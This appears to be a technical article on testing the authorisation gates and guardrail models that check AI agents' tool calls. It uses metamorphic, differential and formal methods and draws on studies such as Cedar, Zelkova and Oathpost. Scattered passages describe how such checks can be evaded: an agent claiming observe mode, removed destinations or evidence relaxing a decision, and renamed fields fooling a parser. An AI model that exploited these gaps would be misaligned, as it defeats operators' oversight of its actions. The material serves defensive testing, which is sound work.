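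One of their examples concerns a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anyone read any file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. To find out whether X permits no more than Y, Zelkova checks whether

$$X \Rightarrow Y$$

holds for every combination of person, action and file. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, looks for a request that makes X true and Y false. It finds none, which proves that everything X allows, Y allows too. The reverse implication fails, since Y lets a student read the class roster and even lets strangers read the folder. X is therefore strictly less permissive.

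Checking both directions gives four possible results: the policies are equivalent, the first is less permissive than the second, the first is more permissive, or each allows something the other doesn't. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy uses a feature it can't handle. In a sample of a million queries, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

These policies only allow or deny. For a gate that can also send calls to review, the strictness relation amounts to two implications:

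$$\text{strict}(x) = \text{allow} \Rightarrow \text{loose}(x) = \text{allow}$$

$$\text{loose}(x) = \text{deny} \Rightarrow \text{strict}(x) = \text{deny}$$

Each of the three forbidden pairs of decisions breaks at least one of them. A solver that can reason about the gate's rules could therefore check the relation with two queries.

Cedar has a similar tool. AWS used it to compare the two versions of the discount policy, and the new one came out as "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit hadn't changed.

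Another example shows a mistake that the strictness relation would miss. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing service lets people view photos they own, as well as public PNG and JPEG files. A developer splits this rule into three to make it easier to read, and one of the new rules forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the new rule also locks owners out of their own private photos. The developer wanted the two versions to behave identically, so they had to check that each version allowed everything the other did.

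A proof of this kind depends on a correct translation from policy to formula. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify five analyses of Cedar policies, including one that checks whether one set of policies allows everything a second set allows. If this analysis reports that it does, that is true for every well-formed request. If it reports a failure, it supplies a real request that only the second set allows. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation gives the first guarantee but not the second, so some of its warnings may be false. The guarantees for Cedar assume that the solver is correct, and they cover only the Lean version. AWS runs a version written in Rust, which its developers test daily against the Lean one on random inputs.

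Speed is a minor obstacle. On eight example applications, Torlak reports median times of under 20 milliseconds to generate a query and under 40 to solve it. The main obstacle is the language the checker is written in. AWS left loops and stored state out of Cedar partly to make this analysis possible. Zhu and Wang's gate is an ordinary JavaScript program, and a guardrail model is a trained network with billions of parameters, so these tools can't analyze either one as it stands. Testers of checkers like these mostly have to rely on a finite set of cases.

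The proof also covers only the policies. In another of AWS's discount rules, the customer's status comes from a signed login token, but the quantity and product type come from the agent's call. If the agent labels a limited edition as an ordinary product, both versions of a policy may allow the discount, even though the proof comparing them is still valid.

### When both checkers loosen together

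The strictness relation compares two checkers only with each other, so it can't detect a fault that loosens both by the same amount. Suppose the full gate and the payload-bound version read the record count through the same function, and a programming error makes that function return 0 whenever the count arrives as text. A call that fetches 80 records with a claim of 50 now appears to fetch none. Both checkers allow the call if nothing else is wrong with it, so the relation holds.

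Proof tools that compare two versions of a policy also miss errors that both versions share. If a company meant to cap refunds at $500 but both versions cap them at $5,000, a solver can correctly prove the two versions equivalent.

One remedy is to compare each new version with the same fixed reference, such as an old release. Backes and colleagues suggest writing a separate policy that defines the most any real policy should permit. In their university example, this boundary policy lets people download files only from the university's own network. If each new version must permit no more than the boundary, a series of small relaxations can't go past it unnoticed. According to AWS, Zelkova's test for publicly accessible storage also uses a fixed policy. It compares the customer's policy with one that admits anonymous users, and reports public access if the customer's is more permissive.

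A fixed boundary catches the $5,000 refund cap if the boundary's author wrote $500, but it misses the faulty record count if the boundary check calls the same faulty function. To catch that error, the tester needs a separate program that reads the count independently, or an expected-outcome test requiring that a call for 80 records with a claim of 50 be denied.

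## Changes that must never relax a decision

The strictness relation compares two checkers on the same case. A tester with only one checker can instead run it on two cases, an aligned case and a copy with a contradiction added. For example, if a gate sends an export of customer records to review, it must not allow the same export after the tester changes the agent's explanation to name the wrong tool.

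Zhu and Wang test this with two conditions. Let *x* be an aligned case, *h* a hard mutation and *d* the gate's decision. Then

$$d(h(x)) \ne \text{allow} \quad \text{and} \quad d(h(x)) \ge d(x)$$

If the gate allows the aligned case, only the first condition can fail, because no decision is less restrictive than "allow". If the gate sends the aligned case to review, the second condition already rules out "allow". None of the aligned cases gets "deny", so in practice the two conditions require the gate to review or deny the changed case.

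A gate that sent every contradiction to review would therefore pass, although the specification requires denial. The expected-outcome tests would catch this error. Its seriousness depends on what a review leads to. In their earlier work on intent certificates, Zhu and Wang count a draft as accepted authority even before anything runs, so a call that exceeds the certificate must either be denied or prompt a request for clarification. The hard-mutation relation is too lenient by that standard, because a review creates a draft.

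The earlier system also shows that the relation needs a ranking of decisions. It has six outcomes (deny, clarify, draft, preflight, confirm and execute), and Zhu and Wang state that these don't form a single order. For some pairs, neither outcome is "at least as restrictive" as the other. A tester could instead divide the outcomes into those that open a path to execution and those that don't, and require every hard mutation to produce an outcome in the second group.

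### Building the 232 checks

The July suite covers eight kinds of task: summarizing records, creating an expense, updating a record, exporting records, deleting a record, making an appointment, publishing a new version of an agent, and searching a knowledge base. Each kind of task starts from one aligned case. The gate allows five of these cases and sends the other three to review because the tool or the policy requires it.

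| Type of case | Per family | In all 8 families |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 8 |
| Hard mutation | 12 | 96 |
| Soft mutation | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 17 | 136 |

The gate passed all 232 checks. These were 136 strictness checks, one per case, and 96 comparisons, one between each hard mutation and its aligned case. Of the comparisons, 60 start from an allowed case and 36 from a reviewed one.

The soft cases don't have this comparison. A soft result also requires at least a review, so the same two conditions apply, and a tester could add 32 checks without writing new cases.

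The total makes the suite look more varied than it is. All 17 cases in a family describe the same task, so a mistake in the aligned case can affect the 16 cases derived from it. Zhu and Wang point out this dependence and report no confidence intervals. Their inventory also lists 13 kinds of hard change, so no family includes every kind.

### Three contradictions in one export

In the earlier export example, the call exports 40 records, the explanation gives 50 as the maximum, and the certificate allows 50. The gate sends this aligned case to review because exports are high risk. The table shows three hard mutations of this case.

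| Mutation | What the tester changes | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The explanation names a search tool, but the call still uses `records.export` | The two tools differ | deny |
| Exceeded bound | The call and the explanation both rise to 200 records | 200 ≤ 50 is false | deny |
| Stale evidence | The explanation carries the digest of an earlier policy | The digest differs from the current one | deny |

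In each row the decision moves from review to deny, so the relation holds. But each mutation is easy to get wrong, and a badly built one can pass for reasons unrelated to the comparison it is meant to test.

For the wrong tool, the tester should name another tool that this request is allowed to use. The gate also checks that the named tool is authorised, and if it isn't, the gate denies the call even when the comparison between explanation and call is broken.

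A tester can get the exceeded-bound case wrong in two ways. If the tester raises only the call to 200, the gate can deny it for exceeding the claim of 50 without checking what the user authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the explanation consistent with the call, so that only the certificate can expose the problem. The explanation also contains a digest of the call, which changes when 40 is raised to 200. If the tester forgets to recompute the digest, the gate would deny the call because of stale evidence, and the test would pass even if the gate ignored record limits.

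The stale digest has to be in a valid format, because a garbled one counts as incomplete evidence and leads to review rather than denial. A stale digest leads to denial even if the rest of the explanation is still true, because an attacker could otherwise reuse an old explanation after the policy or the user's authorisation has changed.

### Keeping everything else valid

Testers of other agent systems also change one thing at a time. *AgentAssay* recommends this for changes to an agent's own components, so that testers can tell which component caused a regression. *AID-Guard* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' actions on outside services, uses 13 mutations that each change one factor and belong to one main security dimension.

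Changing one thing can take several edits. The tester wants to change the result of a single comparison from match to contradiction, and the other edits keep the remaining comparisons at match. Exceeding the record limit, for example, takes edits to the call, the claim and the digest.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that keeps the whole operation fixed, including its arguments, and changes only the evidence that someone permitted it. For example, a refund may be allowed while a delegation is active but forbidden once the delegation is revoked. If the tester raised the refund amount instead, a guardrail model might refuse because of the larger amount, without taking the permission into account.

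Each of the 50 scenarios in the benchmark's language track puts one operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden, so a checker that denies everything gets half of the contexts wrong. But a gate that denies everything satisfies the hard-mutation relation. Zhu and Wang rely on the expected outcomes of their aligned and soft cases to catch such a gate, and only five of the 136 cases require "allow".

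The benchmark also exposes checkers that ignore permission. On its 160 test contexts, Qwen3Guard, which checks content rather than authorisation, allowed all 80 lawful requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two of the eight configurations that Jing and colleagues tested got all 160 right, so capable models can tell lawful requests from forbidden ones when given the policy and evidence.

### Deciding in advance what is hard

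Zhu and Wang label changes as hard or soft in the specification, where changes that look alike can get different labels. A tester who assigns the labels after seeing the gate's answer is only recording what the gate does.

| Soft (review) | Hard (deny) |
|---|---|
| The explanation leaves out the policy rule it relies on | The explanation cites a made-up rule |
| The explanation gives no record limit | The call exceeds the limit in the explanation |
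| The explanation includes the same type of digest twice | The explanation includes an outdated digest |
| The explanation understates the risk | The explanation omits an untrusted web page the agent read |

In the first three rows, information is missing or untidy on the left and contradicts the facts on the right. The last row reverses this pattern. An understated risk level contradicts the server's record, but understating it gains nothing because the gate uses the server's risk level anyway. Leaving out a web page is only an omission, but the server has a record of the page, and leaving it out could hide the source of planted instructions. A rule such as "missing is soft, false is hard" would therefore mislabel both.

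People can disagree about labels even when the policy is written down. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts that Jing and colleagues wrote, and all three agreed on 186. Discussing the other 14 changed three of the majority labels. Jing and colleagues also encoded the labels as formal rules, and two contexts that the experts considered lawful remained unresolved because of a question about who had issued an approval. It is better to leave such cases out of a metamorphic test, because the relation is useful only if the tester is sure that the change makes the case worse.

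Other systems use different rules for when to block an action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gate for high-risk actions that has no "review" outcome. The gate denies the action if a required piece of evidence is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with another. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a gate that can allow, ask or block. It asks when evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and it blocks when evidence contradicts the action or the required proof of origin is missing.

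If a tester deletes the record of a required approval, Zhu and Wang's gate would send the call to review and Wu and colleagues' gate would deny it, while the decision from Zhang and colleagues' gate might depend on whether the action can be undone. A list of hard mutations written for one gate may therefore be wrong for another. But none of the three should allow the call, so the condition $d(h(x)) \ne \text{allow}$ applies to all of them.

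### Changes after approval

A hard change can also happen between the decision and the action. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to one approved recipient. The agent proposes to send 7,500, and the gate allows it and issues a single-use grant for that transfer. If someone then changes the recipient, the grant no longer matches the action and the system blocks it. The system also blocks the transfer if the approval expires before the transfer runs.

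For a tester, the approved transfer is the source case and the transfer about to run is the follow-up. The grant is tied to a digest of the complete action, so changing any relevant field invalidates it, even if the change is as harmless as reducing the amount from 7,500 to 100. This rule never relaxes a decision, but even small corrections need a new one. Wu and colleagues' reference program gave the specified result in all 15 of its lifecycle and mutation checks.

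### Combining two changes

If a case already contains a contradiction, a second defect must not soften the decision. Let *m* be a change that would normally call for review, such as a format error. Then

$$d(m(h(x))) \ge d(h(x))$$

For Zhu and Wang's gate, the right-hand side is "deny", so the left-hand side must also be "deny". The gate meets this requirement because it compares every field it can still read with the server's facts before it acts on a format error.

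Besides the tests with a policy denial in force, Zhu and Wang check several such combinations separately from the 232. In one group, the explanation contains both a duplicate digest, which calls for review, and an outdated one, which calls for denial. In another, a list contains an invalid entry next to a readable one that contradicts the facts, and the format error shouldn't hide the contradiction. The gate denied all 8 cases in each group. A format error also shouldn't be treated as a contradiction, so they tested lists with duplicates or invalid extra entries but no contradiction, and the gate sent all 8 to review.

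The gate would deny a case with both an outdated and a duplicate digest even if it detected only the outdated one. Zhu and Wang therefore also check the results of the individual comparisons. In these cases, for example, the freshness comparison must return "hard" and the completeness comparison "unknown".

The gate that Wu and colleagues specify stops at a format error, so "invalid input" becomes the official reason even if the action also breaks the policy. This can't relax the decision, because the result is "deny" in either case, but it can hide the more serious reason from whoever reads the log. It also means that a legitimate action with a typo gets denied instead of going to a person.

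The second change also has to leave the contradiction in place. Suppose a user authorises an export of either of two collections, A or B, and in the aligned case both the explanation and the call name A. Changing only the explanation or only the call to B creates a contradiction. Changing both produces an ordinary export of B, which should get the same decision as the original. A program that combines hard mutations at random would report that decision as a fault, so it should first check that at least one contradiction remains.

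### When information goes missing

Removing information can make a case look better, as in an attribute-hiding attack. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) describes a policy that denies a request from someone with French and Austrian citizenship but allows it if the Austrian citizenship is missing. A transmission error or an expired certificate could have the same effect, so testers should try removals even when they don't expect an attack.

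If *q* is a request and *q′* is the same request with some information removed, the relation is

$$d(q') \ge d(q) \quad \text{whenever } q' \subseteq q$$

The citizenship policy breaks the rule that losing a fact must never relax a decision. Zhu and Wang's gate satisfies the rule for aligned cases but not for every denied case, because losing the fact that exposes a contradiction can turn a denial into a review.

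The gate also has to distinguish a missing fact from one that never existed. A certificate for a search has no spending limit because a search spends no money, but a certificate for an expense may be missing its limit because of an error. The gate treats a limit as nonexistent only if the parts of the record that describe the operation and its target are complete. If those parts are damaged, the gate treats the limit as unknown and sends the call to review. If the limit is present and valid, the gate uses it even when other fields are damaged.

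Oathpost, a system for checking agents' tool calls, handles missing information differently. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports that when a call has no destination, a rule about network destinations becomes "not applicable" and the call goes through unless another rule denies it, even if the operator has listed the only permitted destinations.

A tester can turn this into a pair of cases. In the source case, Oathpost denies a web request to a host that isn't on the list. In the follow-up, it allows the same request with the destination removed. The decision drops from deny to allow, further than in Zhu and Wang's gate, and no person sees the call.

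Oathpost deliberately skips its destination rule when a call has no destination, and two of the cases that ship with its test suite require this. A tool that sorts a list has no destination, for example, and denying every such call would block a lot of harmless work. The log also records that the rule didn't apply. But some of the places where Oathpost intercepts calls may not pass on a destination even when the tool is about to contact one. Shaw warns that an operator who relies on a list of permitted destinations there gets no control over destinations. A metamorphic test that removes the destination and checks that the decision doesn't relax would flag this problem, which an expected-outcome test written from the specification would miss.

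A gate that denies whenever evidence is missing can still fail the relation. Wu and colleagues don't count a requirement as met while two pieces of evidence conflict. If one record confirms that a recipient is approved and another disputes it, the gate denies the transfer. If the second record never arrives, there is no conflict and the gate may allow the transfer. Their specification requires the gate to receive the complete evidence, but the gate can't detect from the evidence alone that a record it has never seen is missing.

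### Lowering trust in the evidence

A tester can make evidence less trustworthy instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues designed their gate for agents that work from screenshots, web pages and documents, and may misread them. The agent proposes an action, but its statements don't count as evidence. Separate programs read the page's code, the text in its images and the structure it provides for screen readers, then issue certificates for specific facts. Each certificate has a confidence score and a trust label.

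Before allowing an email, for example, the gate needs evidence that the recipient is trusted, that the user intended the text and that the attachment is permitted. Suppose the recipient's certificate has a high-trust label because the user supplied the address. If a tester changes the label to say that the address came from an untrusted page, the gate no longer has acceptable evidence for the recipient and must block the email.

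Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering trust labels can turn "allow" into "block" but never the reverse. Their proof is short:

1. The gate allows an action only if every required fact has an acceptable certificate.
2. If a label is acceptable, every higher label is acceptable too.
3. Lowering a label therefore can't make an unacceptable certificate acceptable.
4. So if a required fact had no acceptable certificate before, it still has none, and a blocked action stays blocked.

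To test this, it is best to start from blocked actions, because the check can't fail on an allowed one.

The second step works only if the ranking puts "trusted user" at the top, at least for the fact that an instruction came from the user. The gate accepts that fact only with the label "trusted user", so if another label ranked higher, lowering that label to "trusted user" would create acceptable evidence. The proof also uses a simplified gate that only allows or blocks, so it doesn't show whether lowering the trust in evidence against an action could turn "block" into "ask".

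The property doesn't extend to deleting certificates. For facts about where content came from, the gate requires at least one trusted certificate and no untrusted ones. If the program that reads the page's code marks a button as trusted and the program that reads images marks it as untrusted, the gate rejects it. Deleting the second certificate removes the reason for the rejection. Consulting fewer programs can also relax a decision. When the gate used only one program, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got past it. When it used all three, it blocked all 140 unsafe actions in the test.

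Zhang and colleagues also replaced the ideal labels with ones that an imperfect parser derived from the benchmarks' data. Across 4,795 comparisons, 117 decisions changed, all from allow to block. They then attacked the parser. None of 493 attempts to disguise the content got past it, but 428 of 600 attacks that removed or renamed the fields describing the content succeeded. An attacker would need access to the system's own infrastructure to change those fields. Even so, the proof does not cover the parser's mistakes. The gate can treat every label correctly and still allow an unsafe action if a missing field leads the parser to assign the wrong label.

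## Cases that must receive the same decision

The relations described so far run in one direction: a stricter checker, or a worse case, must never lead to a more permissive decision. A gate that began denying harmless calls could still satisfy all of them. An equality relation can fail in either direction. It requires a checker to give the same decision on two cases that describe the same action in the same circumstances:

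$$x \equiv y \Rightarrow d(x) = d(y)$$

Suppose a gate allows a search of company filings when a coding agent requests it directly, but denies the same search when it arrives through a web proxy. Unless the policy deliberately treats the two routes differently, one of these decisions is wrong.

None of the 232 metamorphic checks in Zhu and Wang's July suite requires two cases to receive the same decision. A few of their separate checks come close, including three in which the explanation lists the same untrusted source twice and the gate must count it once.

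### Deciding what counts as the same

An equality relation is valid only if the checker is meant to treat the two cases the same. Whether two orderings of the same rules meet this condition depends on the policy language. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) proved for a model of Cedar, AWS's policy language, that reordering or duplicating policies never changes a decision. A tester can therefore shuffle a Cedar policy set and require identical results. In OpenCode, the last matching rule applies, so reordering rules can change the decision, and the same test would report this intended behaviour as a fault.

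Whether two spellings of a command must receive the same decision can depend on the platform. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, moved a gate for shell commands from Windows to Linux and found a rule whose meaning changed. Windows ignores capitalization in the names of environment variables, which store settings such as the location of the system folder. On Linux, changing the capitalization gives the name of a different variable or of one that doesn't exist, so a test that requires the same decision for both spellings is correct only on Windows.

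Both cases must also be tested with the environment in the same state. In Jing's experiments, two commands targeted a folder through a second path to it. When that path was missing from the test machine, the gate's decision on both commands weakened from "deny" to "ask", its term for review. If the source case deletes or moves something and the tester then runs the follow-up on the altered machine, that alteration may explain any difference between the decisions.

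A program can check some claims of sameness. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, rewrote agents' tool calls as Python code and as shell commands, then parsed each version back and required exactly the original tool and arguments. Of 7,182 calls, 6,764 had arguments in a form they could rewrite, and all of these survived the round trip. (The trained models that they tested varied widely: the leading general-purpose models barely changed their decisions, while four of five specialised ones blocked many more harmless calls in shell form.)

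The same arguments may have different effects if two interfaces fill in different defaults. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) therefore require equal decisions only when two actions have the same described effect and would change the application in the same way. Even then, they don't let an approval obtained through one interface authorise the action through another.

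### Metamorphic and differential testing

Running one call through several routes resembles an older method called differential testing, in which the tester gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Mang and colleagues, 2023) describes differential testing as comparing *P*(*x*) with *Q*(*x*), the outputs of two programs for the same input, and metamorphic testing as comparing *P*(*x*) with *P*(*x′*), the outputs of one program for an input and a changed version of it.

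They illustrate the difference with a faulty program for the Fourier transform, which converts a sequence of numbers into the frequencies it contains. Each output is the sum of the input numbers after each is multiplied by its own multiplier, and the programmer has typed the wrong constant into the formula for the multipliers. One metamorphic relation for the transform is that adding 1 to the first input number must add 1 to every output. The faulty program satisfies this relation because the first number's multiplier is 1 whatever the constant is. Comparing the program with a correct implementation exposes the error. A relation that changed the second number would also expose it, because that number's multiplier depends on the constant.

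Differential testing needs a second program and misses any mistake that both programs share. When the programs disagree, it also doesn't show which one is right. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about self-driving software, where two versions may choose different but equally safe manoeuvres. The paper's tool combines differential and metamorphic testing. It changes a simulated driving scene, for example by adding a pedestrian, and measures how badly each version breaks a relation between its behaviour before and after the change. It then searches for scenes in which one version breaks the relation much more than the other. Such a difference bears on safety, while a difference in steering alone may not.

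The daily comparison of Cedar's Rust and Lean versions is differential testing of a safety checker. Disselkoen and colleagues report that it found 10 bugs, and that tests of other general properties found another 11. Six of those 11 came from testing that a policy printed as text and read back equals the original.

Disselkoen and colleagues first generate a description of the data, then policies and requests that fit it. If a program generated policies and requests independently, most of the policies would refer to people or files that don't exist. Both versions would then mostly handle errors, and their agreement would be little evidence that they apply the rules the same way.

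The strictness relation is a metamorphic test if the checker's configuration counts as part of the input. Otherwise, it is a differential test that checks whether the results are ordered instead of whether they are equal. Oathpost, the system for checking agents' tool calls, has both metamorphic and differential tests.

### One policy at four interception points

Oathpost can intercept a tool call at four places:

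- a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's own program;
- a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools;
- a proxy on the agent's network connection;
- a hook, which is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

All four describe the call to one policy service, which returns "allow" or "deny" with the result of every rule. The service evaluates the policy with two separately written engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. In effect, it runs a differential test on every live call.

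An operator who writes one policy expects it to mean the same thing at all four places. The shared service doesn't guarantee this, because the code at each place builds its own description of the call. That code might drop an argument, change a number, or act wrongly on the answer. Shaw therefore uses the wrapper as the baseline and requires each of the other three paths to match it on every case that path can carry.

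The comparison covers eight fields, including the decision, the result of each rule, any changes the service makes to the arguments, and the risk level. A recorder between each interception point and the service captures the actual request and response, and a dummy tool shows whether the call reached it. The audit log must contain exactly one matching entry for each call.

As a control, Shaw resent the wrapper's request, changing only the label that names the interception point. The service's answer didn't change in any of the 1,540 cases it could evaluate. The label therefore doesn't affect the service's decisions, and if two paths differ on one of these cases, the difference should come from the code at the interception points.

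### Twins that observe and enforce

Oathpost can run a policy in two modes. In enforce mode, it blocks the calls that the policy denies. In observe mode, it evaluates the policy and records the decision, but always lets the call proceed. Operators use observe mode to see what a new policy would block before they enforce it.

The test suite makes two copies of every role in the policy, identical except for the mode, and sends the same call under each. Shaw calls this comparison a metamorphic relation. The source case is the call under one twin, the follow-up is the call under the other, and the relation treats two outputs differently:

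| Decision under both twins | Enforce twin | Observe twin |
|---|---|---|
| allow | call proceeds | call proceeds |
| deny | call is stopped | call proceeds |

The recorded decisions must match, while the effect on the call must follow the table. Checking only whether the call proceeded would flag the intended difference on every denied case as a failure, and checking only the recorded decision would miss an observe twin that blocks calls.

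If observe mode and enforce mode recorded different decisions for the same request, observe mode would give operators a misleading preview. They might see no denials for a week, switch to enforce mode and find legitimate work blocked. The service reads the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller claims, because an agent could otherwise escape a denial by claiming to be in observe mode.

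### 1,360 cases without expected answers

Oathpost's suite came with 186 cases, and the service can evaluate 180 of them. Shaw added 1,360 generated cases without expected answers. The only requirement is that the paths and the two engines agree.

This makes it easy to test inputs whose correct treatment would take some thought to work out. More than half of the generated cases (720) combine four network policies with 30 ways of writing an internet address and six file paths. Another 324 vary the caller's role, how the caller logged in and on whose behalf the call is made. The rest include values that programs often interpret differently, such as very large integers, negative zero, numbers written as text, letters that look alike and deeply nested data.

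Each generated case sends one spelling of an address through all four paths unchanged, without comparing it with other spellings. The test therefore passes if every path allows an unusual spelling of a forbidden address. To catch that, a tester would add a metamorphic relation requiring the same decision for every spelling of one address.

The table shows how each path compared with the wrapper on the 1,540 cases.

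| Path | Same result | Different result | No decision | Path couldn't carry the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 |
| Hook | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 |

That makes 1,865 equal comparisons per run, and three runs gave identical outcomes. This is good evidence of consistency for the cases tested, but only for one system. Shaw built both Oathpost and its tests, and the requests are synthetic.

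### The one defect

Each of the five cases without a decision asked for an enormous number of search results, where the policy allows at most 100. On the other three paths, the service received the call and denied it. The hook stopped before sending the call to the service, because it first measured the length of the input with a library that can't write out integers of $2^{53}$ (about 9 quadrillion) or more, and it treated the library's error as a sign that the input was too long.

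In sessions set to refuse any call that has no decision, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. In other sessions, the hook gave no verdict, and the call passed to the coding agent's own permission check.

In the sessions that refuse, the call fails on all four paths, so a test that compared only whether the tool ran would have passed. Shaw's suite detected the problem because it requires a decision from the service and counts a missing decision as a failure.

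The suite's original cases contained no integer that large. The developers had separately tested such values only on the wrapper and the proxy, which both handle them correctly. Finding the defect required sending an extreme value through the hook, which handled $2^{53} - 1$ normally when Shaw tested it alone.

The faulty check also ran before the code that translates a call into a question for the service, although that code is the more obvious place to look for a fault. Shaw advises builders to review size limits, parsers and similar early checks, because each is built on its own assumption about what the service will accept.

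### Cases that a path can't carry

The hook couldn't express 1,188 of the 1,540 cases (77%). Each path has test code, called an adapter, that checks before sending a case whether the path can express it without changing its meaning. If it can't, the suite lists the case as "not expressible" with a reason, and never counts it as agreement.

Counting these cases as agreement would have made the hook appear to match the wrapper on 1,535 of 1,540 cases (99.7%), when it actually matched on 347. Many of the passes would have been vacuous, meaning that the test passed without making the intended comparison.

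Most of the hook's gap comes from the test code. The test adapter presents every tool as an MCP tool, but a real coding agent also has its own tools for opening files and web pages, and the hook can determine a destination from those. Shaw attributes 857 of the 1,188 missing cases to such limits of the adapter and 331 to the hook itself. For the MCP gateway, 878 are attributed to the adapter and 317 to the gateway. This division is based on reading the source code, and only a better adapter would show whether the cases attributed to the adapter agree. All 367 of the proxy's missing cases come from limits of the proxy itself. For example, an ordinary web request has no field for the chain of people and agents on whose behalf it is made.

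The gaps are also uneven across the policy:

| Rules tested | Cases | MCP gateway | Network proxy | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on arguments | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Destination of the call | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| On whose behalf the call is made | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |

The agreement results are therefore strong evidence for argument limits on every path and for destination rules on the proxy, but they provide almost no evidence about destination rules at the gateway or the hook. A single total of 1,865 doesn't show this difference, so a tester should report coverage for each kind of rule on each path. Oathpost's suite also does not report an overall pass if it couldn't measure a path at all, unless the tester waives that path by name.

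### Two spellings for every claim

A gate that gives every case the same decision satisfies every equality relation, so Jing's tests of the command gate also require some decisions to differ. The gate returns allow, ask or deny based on a command's action, the files it affects and the identity of the program. Commands with the same effect must get the same decision even if they look different, while commands that look the same must get different decisions if their effects differ in a way that matters to the policy. The tests are organized in six tables with 78 rows in total. Each table tests one mechanism, and every claim appears in at least two spellings.

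Suppose a gate denies every command that contains `rm`, the Linux command for deleting files. It fails the equality requirement if it denies `rm` on a protected file but allows another command that deletes the same file. It fails the difference requirement if it denies `rm` on a scratch file that the agent is allowed to delete. To meet both requirements, the gate has to base its decision on the command's effect.

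The real gate must handle harder versions of this problem. A path that appears to be inside the agent's workspace may lead through a link to a file elsewhere, so the gate follows links before it decides. One test table checks that the gate recognises a renamed copy of a program.

The difference requirement is harder to apply than the equality requirement. Two actions with different effects can both deserve denial, so different effects don't always require different decisions. The tester has to choose pairs whose decisions must differ, which takes some of the same knowledge as writing an expected-outcome test. Jing also adds valid requests to any set of deliberately broken ones, to detect a gate that refuses everything.

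One of the tables, with only seven rows, exposed a defect much like the one in Oathpost. Jing's 313 cases from the earlier Windows study had not revealed it. The gate accepts a command either as text or as a structured request, and the code that prepares text inputs gave one field a different role from the code that prepares structured ones, so the same request got opposite decisions depending on its format.

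Another fault was in the test data. The tables separated columns with a character that also appears in commands, so one row disappeared without an error. It was the only row with a pipeline, a command that passes one program's output to another. Jing wrote both the gate's rules and its small test tables, so they may share blind spots. A lost row, however, is easy to catch, because the test program can compare the number of cases it ran with the number it should have run.

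## Applying the relations to guardrail models

The gates tested so far apply written rules, and for some of them a short proof shows that worse evidence can't make the decision more lenient. A guardrail model has no such proof because it learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that its score moves in the right direction when the content gets worse. Testers can run the same relations on it, but a violation is harder to interpret. The model may be wrong, its output may vary between runs, or the tester's rewrite may have changed the meaning of the text.

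### Order without a guarantee

A model can violate an ordering that holds in its training data. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) give the example of loan-decision software. In their five training examples, customers with longer contracts never get smaller loans. A small decision tree can fit all five and still offer someone with an income of $30,000 a high loan for a contract length of 9 but only a medium loan for a contract length of 10.

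They call a model monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the output while everything else stays fixed:

$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ and } \ x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne i \ \Rightarrow\ M(x) \le M(x')$$

The hard-mutation relation has the same form, with an added contradiction in place of a longer contract.

To test a model whose workings they can't inspect, Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate it. A solver then looks for two inputs that break the order in the tree, and they try this pair on the real model. If the real model also breaks the order, they have found a violation; otherwise, they use the pair to improve the tree and search again. In tests on 90 models, this search could find violations more effectively than methods based on random inputs. If the solver finds no such pair, this shows that the tree is monotone but not that the real model is.

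The method requires ordered features, such as income. A guardrail model reads free text, so the tester has to write a worse version and be sure that it is worse. Most studies of guardrail models avoid this difficulty by making a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, and measuring the flip rate, which is the share of related cases on which the label changes.

### Thresholds, instructions and model swaps

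One way to make a guardrail model stricter does preserve the order. Suppose the model gives every text a safety score, and the operator passes only texts that reach a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 can't let anything new through, because

$$s(x) \ge 0.6 \Rightarrow s(x) \ge 0.5$$

The strictness relation therefore holds for every text, even if the model scores it wrongly. Shieldstral's score measures harm instead of safety, so its operator would lower the threshold to make the model stricter. Qwen3Guard's strict mode is likewise at least as restrictive as its loose mode, because the two differ only in how they count the label "controversial".

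This argument holds only if each text has one fixed score. If a tester runs the model separately for each threshold, the same text might score 0.48 in the first run and 0.61 in the second, so the looser setting blocks it and the stricter one passes it. The test program should compute the score once and apply both thresholds to it. This tests the code around the model but not what the model has learned.

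Instructions give no such guarantee. Shieldstral reads its instruction about strictness as text, so a stricter instruction produces a new score with no fixed relation to the old one. Even the wording of a policy can matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports on four language models that judged cases under policies reworded without a change in meaning. On clear-cut cases, the rewording flipped between 2.7% and 6.5% of labels beyond the variation between reruns. (For one model, the figure rises from 6.5% to 21.5% if unreadable answers count as flips.)

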